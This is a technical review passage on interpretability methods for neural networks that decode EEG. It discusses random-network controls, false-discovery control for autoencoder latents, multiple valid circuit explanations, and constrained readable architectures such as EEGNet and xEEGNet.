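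The same exchange would work for the alpha unit. Researchers could choose two recordings with different alpha power but the same overall amplitude, and copy the unit's activity from the recording with more alpha into the other. If the network uses the unit as a measure of alpha, its output should shift in the same direction as it does when real alpha is added to the recording. Copying from a recording with equal alpha but a different amplitude should leave the output unchanged. If the output stays the same in both cases, the network may not use the unit, or other units may carry the same information. *AudioSAE* found the latter in a speech network, where erasing one vowel took more than a thousand latents.

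### Untrained networks and repeated runs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test interpretability methods on networks with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. It draws on a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to distinguish the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for chance.

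As a control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the latents got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes part of the autoencoder instead. It freezes the encoder or decoder at random values and compares the latents with those of a fully trained autoencoder.

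Jeon and colleagues compared six trained EEG networks with untrained copies by fitting a simple classifier to the features of each. The untrained copy did at least as well for three of the six networks when recognising sleep stages, and for three when recognising emotions. For emotions and imagined movements, none of the trained networks beat a classifier given only the power in five frequency bands. So a researcher who can read alpha power from a hidden layer may have found something just as easy to read from the recording.

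One untrained copy is not enough, because two copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a rule for how many to use. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), reached when the trained network beats all of them, so a test with 20 can get below 0.05. For the alpha unit, researchers would search each random network for its best alpha detector, just as they searched the trained one.

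Some random networks will probably contain good alpha detectors, since even random filters can distinguish frequencies. If so, the tuning of the unit in the trained network would not be evidence of learning, though the unit may still track alpha. The case for its importance would have to rest on how later layers use it.

Repeated training runs can show whether a feature exists only in one run. *SALVE* (2025) describes ten autoencoders trained on the same network with different random seeds. Each learned a distinct set of latents, but suppressing the main latent for a class had similar effects on the network's accuracy in all ten. A name given to an individual latent might therefore not hold in another run, even though the conclusion about the class did. Cao and colleagues used a single autoencoder for most of the combinations in their study and did not repeat the matched comparison with other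 seeds.

### Picking latents without fooling oneself

If researchers test each of an autoencoder's 6,144 latents (the number in *AudioSAE*) against a label at the usual 5% level, about 300 will match by chance. Choosing the best layer by its test score also inflates results. When Jeon and colleagues did this instead of choosing the layer on separate data, the score rose by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191.

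Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits the share of false discoveries with a statistical method called knockoffs. It creates an artificial twin for each latent, which correlates with the other latents in the same way but has no link of its own to the label. A classifier then receives all the latents and all the twins. If β_j is its weight on latent j and β̃_j its weight on the twin, the score of the latent is

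W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

A latent with no link to the label is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores is an estimate of how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. For a target of 10%, the method keeps all latents that score at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of latents with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W_j ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

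Enkhbayar tested 512 very active latents of a small language model for an association with the sentiment of film reviews. The method kept 129, of which about 13 could be expected to be false positives.

The guarantee depends on the twins imitating the latents accurately. Enkhbayar built them from a normal distribution, although latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also treats the other 383 latents as noise, but a latent related to sentiment could still fail a strict test. "Real" in the paper's title means only that a latent is associated with the label. In EEG, a detector of eye movement and a detector of alpha would both pass the same test for a label such as "eyes closed".

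Latents are probably more useful for forming hypotheses about what a feature represents than for testing them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of and less good at acting on known ones. In one evaluation they review, of 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on latents did no better than those trained on the model's original activity. On this view, a latent that reacts to alpha gives researchers a hypothesis, which they then have to test with edits, new recordings and changes to the network.

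### Can several explanations fit one network?

More than one explanation may pass even a long series of tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These two give the same answers but different intermediate results.

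The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 that made no errors, and on average the units in each could be interpreted as logical steps in 536 different ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might hold the intermediate results. They counted a match only if swapping activity between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

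When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any function, however complicated, to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. A powerful enough translation can perform the algorithm's whole computation itself, as the later layers can behind a readable first layer. The match is informative only if researchers restrict the translation, for example to weighted sums, and that restriction is an assumption about how the network stores information.

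Méloux and colleagues suggest that conflicting explanations of a network may not matter if an explanation only has to predict and control the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition, and defends using different descriptions for different purposes. That defense is persuasive for descriptions that can all be true, such as "alpha detector" and a list of the unit's weights. It is less persuasive for the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of description fixed and still found explanations that contradict one another. "Alpha power" and "eye movement" conflict in the same way, and a hospital would want to know which one its network measures.

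*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes richer interventions, which can rule out more candidate explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always help, because two can be equally simple. If several explanations remain after testing, researchers should report all of them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 circuits extracted from five language models for a simple copying task, some using common words and others using rare words. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of words also worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. The differences were partly superficial, since the search method had apparently picked different versions of one mechanism.

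In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small, an older language model, with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work, and turned each circuit into a short statement about where the computation happens. Pairs of statements from different settings disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance.

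The two studies are hard to compare because Makou and colleagues mainly varied the inputs, while Mahale varied the method of analysis. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task, and more than half of the settings produced no circuit. Still, it gives reason for caution about relying on a single circuit extracted with a single set of options.

There is also evidence of real redundancy. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. In Yavuz's experiment with intermediate answers, the full group of 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons and could each flip the answer alone.

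Readable components make an explanation easier to state, but they do not make it unique. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied 50 trained copies of a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which has 64 named cell types and wiring that follows an anatomical map. Dhawan started from a fixed core of cell types and searched for a few additions that would preserve each copy's tuning to the direction of movement. The search succeeded in 25 copies. All 25 solutions included the cell type Mi1, but the rest of the solution varied. Keeping only the known anatomical motion pathways was enough in four copies. An explanation could therefore be correct for one copy and wrong for most of the others.

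*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that some claims take much less testing to support than others. A single example proves that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, but proving that no smaller one is sufficient means ruling out every smaller circuit. Yavuz could check every subset because 12 neurons have only 4,096 of them. Similarly, one well-controlled experiment can show that alpha power affects the alpha unit, but support for the claim that the unit responds to nothing else depends on which alternatives researchers have tested.

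## Which constraints keep later layers readable, and at what cost?

Some researchers restrict the later layers too, rather than only testing hidden features after training, so that bands and sensors stay separate further into the network. Many of these designs decode EEG.

### One scalp map per band

Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2018), in *EEGNet*, attribute the difficulty of reading convolutional weights to "cross-filter-map connectivity". They mean that a filter usually takes input from every feature map of the layer before. Let y_{j,e}[n] be the output of first-layer filter j at electrode e. In an ordinary second layer, such as ShallowNet's, unit s computes

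u_s[n] = Σ_j Σ_e b_{s,j,e} · y_{j,e}[n]

The unit has a separate scalp map of weights for every filter. EEGNet has a depthwise layer in this position, so each unit takes input from only one filter:

u_j[n] = Σ_e b_{j,e} · y_{j,e}[n]

The weights now form one scalp map for filter j. EEGNet can also learn two maps per filter. With 8 filters, 64 electrodes and two maps per filter, the layer has 1,024 weights, whereas an ordinary layer with the same 16 outputs would have 8,192.

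EEGNet does not constrain its first-layer filters to pass a single frequency band. Lawhern and colleagues estimated each filter's frequency by counting its cycles, so three cycles in a quarter of a second meant about 12 Hz. For one person who imagined movements, they compared the scalp maps of the 12 Hz filters with those from a traditional method that splits EEG into fixed bands, and some pairs correlated at 0.93.

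The bands stay separate only until EEGNet's next block, which summarises each map over half a second and then mixes all the maps with a pointwise convolution. After that, every feature can depend on every band. The image network with eight named filters at every depth had the same arrangement, and in both networks most of what a reader would need to know is in the mixing weights.

Recent designs still follow this plan. *A Compact xDAWN-Guided Spatio-Temporal Network with Filter-Bank Convolution for P300 Detection* (2026) describes a network whose six filters start as standard EEG bands, from 1–4 Hz to 30–40 Hz. A depthwise layer learns separate spatial weights for each band, and a separable convolution like EEGNet's then mixes the bands. The spatial weights apply to 16 components that an earlier step computes from the electrodes, so a reader has to multiply two sets of weights to find the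 weight on each electrode.

Lawhern and colleagues also measured how much a trained EEGNet depended on each of its four filters, which had one scalp map each. Participants watched two scenes per second and pressed a button whenever they saw a person or a vehicle. The network had to tell these target images from the rest, and it scored 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Setting filter 3 to zero lowered the score by 0.014, and setting filter 4 to zero lowered it by 0.031. Removing both lowered it by 0.085, almost twice the sum of the separate drops, so each filter apparently compensated for part of the other's absence.

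Lawhern and colleagues conclude that filters 1 and 4 capture the most important features. But on its own, filter 3 scored 0.820 and filter 1 scored 0.797, so the ranking depends on which other filters remain. These scores come from one randomly chosen split of the data. Filter 1 also showed activity over the left motor cortex, which fits the button presses because nearly all participants were right-handed. The network may therefore recognise some targets by the hand movement.

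### Keeping bands apart until the last layer

Borra, Fantozzi and Magosso (2020), in *Interpretable and lightweight convolutional neural network for EEG decoding*, argue that features may still be hard to interpret when ordinary layers follow a readable one, and they criticize an earlier network of their own on these grounds. Their new network, Sinc-ShallowNet, has 32 sinc filters and a depthwise layer with two scalp maps per filter. It then applies a nonlinearity, averages over half-second windows and computes the class scores as weighted sums. The network combines frequency bands only in these sums, so each term of a score comes from one band, one scalp map and one window.

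In the version for executed movements, the last layer has 10,752 weights to read, one for each combination of 64 maps, 42 windows and four classes. The cutoffs don't show how important each band is, so Borra and colleagues also measured how strongly the class scores changed with each filter's output.

They tested whether mixing would help by adding a pointwise convolution before the nonlinearity in the original network. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points from 91.2% on executed movements and fell by 2.6 points from 72.8% on imagined movements, but neither change was statistically significant. With 14 people in one dataset and nine in the other, the test could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. The number of bands mattered more, since using 8 filters instead of 32 lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

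### Relations with a fixed formula

A hidden unit can also measure a relation between sensors, such as the lag between two electrodes. Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues (2021), in *EEGminer*, let training choose the frequencies but fixed the formula for the relation. Their filters have the frequency response

F(f) = exp(−(|f − μ|/α)^β), where α = h / (2·(ln 2)^(1/β))

Here μ is the centre of the band, h its width at half height and β its shape. The response is a bell curve when β is 2 and approaches the rectangle of an ideal sinc filter as β grows. Ludwig and colleagues wanted gentle slopes because moving the edge of a rectangle slightly changes the response at almost no frequency, which gives training little to work with. (Real sinc filters do train, because cutting them short softens their edges.)

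The next step has no trained weights. It calculates the average strength of each filtered signal, the absolute correlation between pairs of electrodes, or their phase locking value:

PLV = |(1/T) · Σ_n e^(i(φ₁[n] − φ₂[n]))|

In this formula, φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases at the two electrodes and T is the number of time points. The phase locking value is 1 if the lag between the electrodes never changes and close to 0 if it drifts. For the earlier 10 Hz wave that reaches a second electrode late, it is 1 for any constant lag, while the absolute correlation is 1 with no lag, 0 at 25 milliseconds and 1 again at 50 milliseconds. Neither measure depends on the strength of the waves, whereas the square of their sum does. A linear classifier then weighs the results, so each weight applies to a quantity with a known definition.

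Ludwig and colleagues compared EEGminer with less restricted networks on three tasks. The first two used recordings from 761 people, and the third used those from 15 people watching film clips. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Network | Music or rest | Female or male | Positive or negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGminer, signal strength | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
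| EEGminer, correlation | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EEGminer, phase locking | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| EEGNet | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| ShallowNet | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On the emotion task, the scores varied so much between groups of people (standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.15) that the ranking means little. The design's drawback is clearer on the female-or-male task. Researchers have to choose the relation before training, and with signal strength alone the network scored 0.69, well below EEGNet.

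A known formula can also be described misleadingly. Ludwig and colleagues report that fast activity at a left temporal electrode is more strongly coupled with slow activity at a right frontal one during music. But the product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero over a whole recording, so a correlation can't link two separate bands. The coupling must come from frequencies that both filters pass, and the filters' gentle slopes make such overlap likely.

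### Turning ShallowNet into a network with 168 parameters

Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025), in *xEEGNet*, made the whole network readable by rebuilding ShallowNet one part at a time. The network had to classify four-second EEG recordings as coming from people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia or healthy people. The recordings were made with 19 electrodes on 88 people resting with their eyes closed. The researchers split these people into training, validation and test groups in 50 different ways.

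Zanola and colleagues first checked how training had changed ShallowNet's 40 first-layer filters. The weights had hardly changed, so the filters were still nearly random, yet the trained network had the highest median accuracy of all the versions in the study. They conclude that the first layer's features are unlikely to be the ones that contribute most. However, ShallowNet's second layer has 30,440 parameters for combining the random filters into better ones, much as image networks with frozen random filters do. Training also used a low learning rate and a stopping rule that often selected ShallowNet's state after one or two passes through the data, so longer training might have changed the filters more.

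Because the filters had barely moved, the researchers replaced them with fixed ones. One intermediate version had 127 filters, one for every combination of seven frequency bands. They then removed combinations in stages until only the seven single bands remained.

| Part | ShallowNet | xEEGNet |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 40 trained filters | 7 frozen filters, one per band |
| Second layer | 40 units that each combine all filters and electrodes | 7 units with one scalp map each |
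| Averaging after squaring | 27 overlapping windows of 0.6 seconds | The whole four seconds |
| Last layer | 3,243 parameters | 21 weights |
| All trained parameters | 34,803 | 168 |

The bands are 1–4, 4–8, 8–12, 12–16, 16–20, 20–28 and 28–45 Hz. If x_{b,e} is the recording from electrode e after the filter for band b, the complete network is

u_b[n] = Σ_e a_{b,e} · x_{b,e}[n]
P_b = mean over n of (g_b · u_b[n] + o_b)²
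z_c = Σ_b w_{c,b} · 10·log₁₀(P_b)
p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The first line applies the scalp map of band b, which has 19 weights. The second line computes the band's power, after a normalisation step that contributes a scale g_b and an offset o_b. The third line adds up the seven powers in decibels to give a score for class c, and the last line turns the scores into probabilities. Together, the four lines use 133 scalp weights, 14 scales and offsets, and 21 weights in the last layer.

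A reader can calculate the effect of any change from these formulas. Suppose the weight on 4–8 Hz is 0.1 higher for Alzheimer's than for healthy people. Doubling P_b for this band adds 3.01 decibels, which raises the Alzheimer's score by 0.301 relative to the healthy one. The odds of Alzheimer's against healthy then increase by a factor of e^0.301, or about 1.35, whatever the power in the other six bands.

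The weights were partly consistent across the 50 splits. The 4–8 Hz band always counted most towards Alzheimer's and the 16–20 Hz band always counted most towards healthy people, in line with known differences between these groups. But the 8–12 Hz band counted most towards healthy people in 40 splits and towards frontotemporal dementia in the other ten. The network is therefore readable in every split, but what a reader learns about this band depends on who was in the training data. The scalp maps also show raw weights, so a large weight does not necessarily show where a signal is, as Haufe and colleagues explained.

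### What the small network can't compute

xEEGNet averages over four seconds, so a burst of activity in the first second has the same effect as one in the last. For the same reason, the network can't measure how quickly a band's strength rises and falls.

A model with only one scalp map per band retains very little information about the phase relations between electrodes, because it has no second measurement to separate the lag between electrodes from their amplitudes. It can't detect phase relations between bands at all, such as a fast wave that appears only at the peaks of a slow one.

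The network is also limited in how it can combine bands. With opposite weights, it can use the ratio of two powers, because log P₁ − log P₂ = log(P₁/P₂). A filter that passes two bands would measure roughly P₁ + P₂, which is high when either band is strong, but Zanola and colleagues removed such filters while developing xEEGNet. No choice of weights lets the network classify by whether exactly one of two bands is strong. If the four combinations of strong and weak are equally common, a two-class version of xEEGNet could classify at most three of them correctly.

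Losing these features had little effect on accuracy in the dementia task. ShallowNet's median accuracy across splits was 1.5 points higher than xEEGNet's 53.7%, but its mean was 0.3 points lower than xEEGNet's. Guessing would give 33.3%. Across all the versions between the two networks, accuracy did not correlate with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

The choice of test group made a far larger difference. xEEGNet's accuracy ranged from 34.4% on one test group to 74.5% on another, and ShallowNet scored 43.8% and 62.0% on the same two groups. Each test group had only about nine people. About 72% of the variation was explained by how well the network's outputs separated the Alzheimer's patients from the healthy people in the test group.

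Zanola and colleagues also tried plain logistic regression on the average power in the seven bands. Its median accuracy was 1.3 points below xEEGNet's and 2.8 points below ShallowNet's. When they used xEEGNet's seven power values as inputs instead, the regression's accuracy rose by 1.2 points. They attribute xEEGNet's small advantage to its last layer, but replacing that layer with logistic regression preserved almost all of the advantage. The learned scalp maps are a more likely explanation, though a difference of about one point may be too small to need one.

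ShallowNet also works by squaring, averaging and taking logarithms, so the comparison mainly shows how much accuracy is lost by simplifying a network that already relied on band power, not how much phase relations could add. DICE-net, which also receives a measure of coupling between electrodes, had distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in the same dataset with 83.3% accuracy, compared with ShallowNet's 79.7%. But the two results come from different ways of splitting the data, and DICE-net has 170.5 million parameters, so the coupling measure may not explain its higher accuracy.

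### A network that runs backwards

In *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, Schirrmeister and Ball (2025) left the main network complex and looked for ways to display what it had learned. They used a hospital collection of 2,993 recordings labelled as pathological or not, and gave the network two-second clips from 21 electrodes.

The network is invertible, so it can turn its output back into the exact recording. Its basic step splits the data into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and changes only the first:

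y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂)
y₂ = x₂

The function f can be any small network, because subtracting f(y₂) from y₁ always restores x₁. Training maps the recordings of each class to a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the network classifies a new recording by comparing its probability under the two clouds. The network was 85.5% accurate, better than EEGNet and ShallowNet.

Running the network backwards from the centre of each cloud produces one typical recording per class. The typical healthy recording, for example, had stronger alpha waves at the back of the head. Schirrmeister and Ball warn that a wave in such a recording may be predictive only in combination with other features.

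They therefore also searched for a signal at one electrode that would make the network favour a class whatever the other electrodes recorded. They filled the other electrodes with signals from real recordings. Large slow waves at the temples pointed to pathology, and alpha waves at some other electrodes pointed to a healthy recording. For several electrodes, they found no signal that was clearly informative alone. The network may ignore these electrodes or use them only in combination with others, and a search that changes one electrode at a time can't distinguish the two.

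The typical recordings also differed unexpectedly: their average voltages at the forehead were far apart, which suggested a difference in extremely slow activity. When Schirrmeister and Ball removed everything above 0.5 Hz and retrained the network, it was still 75.4% accurate. A much simpler statistical model that received only three numbers per electrode was equally accurate. Comparing the recordings directly confirmed that slow activity was stronger at the forehead in healthy recordings and at the temples in pathological ones. One possible reason is that patients move their eyes less.

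The retrained networks show that the slow activity carries information about the diagnosis. They are weaker evidence that the original network relies on it, because that network could also use the other frequencies. Removing the slow activity from the original network's input, without retraining, would test this.

### Does a visible copy explain the original?

Schirrmeister and Ball also trained a small network to imitate the invertible one's predicted probabilities. The copy has 64 patterns, each consisting of a scalp map s_k and a one-second waveform f_k. For pattern k it computes

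h_k[n] = Σ_e s_{k,e} · x_e[n]
c_k = mean over n of |cos(h_k[n … n+63], f_k)|

The cosine similarity is 1 if a stretch of the combined signal has exactly the shape of the waveform, −1 if it has the shape of the waveform's mirror image, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A weighted sum of the 64 averages c_k determines the probability of pathology. The researchers could display every part of this network. Regular alpha and beta waves counted towards a healthy classification, while slower or more irregular waves counted towards a pathological one.

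The copy matched 88.8% of the original's predictions and was 82.6% accurate on the true labels, compared with 85.5% for the original. Two accurate classifiers often agree because both are usually right. At these accuracies, they would agree 73% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

There are only two classes, so whenever the networks disagree, exactly one of them is right. If both percentages refer to the same recordings, only the original was right in about 7% of cases, only the copy was right in about 4%, and both were wrong in about 10%. The copy therefore repeated about 71% of the original's mistakes, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were unrelated.

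The shared mistakes suggest that the copy learned something specific to the original, but some recordings may be hard for any network. Researchers could test this by training the same 64-pattern network on the true labels instead of the original's predictions. If this network agreed with the original as often as the copy does, the copy's agreement would reflect the task and would be weak evidence that it had learned anything specific to the original.

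Schirrmeister and Ball suggest that the original network uses further features or interactions that the copy can't represent. Amplitude may be one of these features. The copy uses cosine similarity, which compares only shapes, so doubling the amplitude of a whole recording doesn't change its output. The original can respond to amplitude, and the signals it associated with pathology included large slow waves. Doubling the amplitude of real recordings would show whether the original's predictions change. Similar edits to single frequency bands or to the lags between electrodes could test how well the copy matches the original on inputs where agreement is less likely to come from easy cases.

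Different intermediate steps can produce the same output, so even perfect agreement between the two networks would not show that they have the same hidden features. The copy can suggest which patterns in the recording affect the original's output, but it can't replace tests of the original's hidden units.

### Must readability cost accuracy?

A less restricted network can do better only if its extra features help with the task and there is enough data to learn them. In EEG, often neither condition seems to be met. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues compared EEGNet with a ResNet, which does not separate time and space as EEGNet does. EEGNet's accuracy was 52% and the ResNet's 53% in classifying responses to three kinds of image, and 63% and 58% for two sounds. EEGNet's constraints therefore reduced accuracy little on the first task and may have improved it on the second. Jeon and colleagues' own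 large network did not outperform a simple classifier of band power on most of their tests.

One explanation is that band power contains most of the usable information in these tasks. Another is that there are too few recordings for a large network to learn anything subtler. Lawhern and colleagues' results with EEGNet fit the second explanation. A deeper, less restricted network usually did worse than EEGNet when trained on one person's data, but the two performed about equally well when trained on data from several people, which gave them 10 to 15 times as much. Keeping a network readable could therefore reduce performance more as datasets grow, even if it barely does so today.

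Before restricting a network, researchers can estimate what it would lose. They could train an unrestricted network and apply Hessel and Lee's additive projection, which removes everything that depends on combinations of bands. If the outputs barely change, a design that never mixes bands could in principle replace the network. If they change a lot, the restricted design would have to reach the same answers in a different way.

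Constraining a network can also have drawbacks that accuracy does not measure. In the dementia study, the researchers removed everything below 1 Hz before training, and xEEGNet's lowest band starts there. A network built this way can be readable from input to output without revealing a signal like the slow forehead activity that Schirrmeister and Ball discovered.
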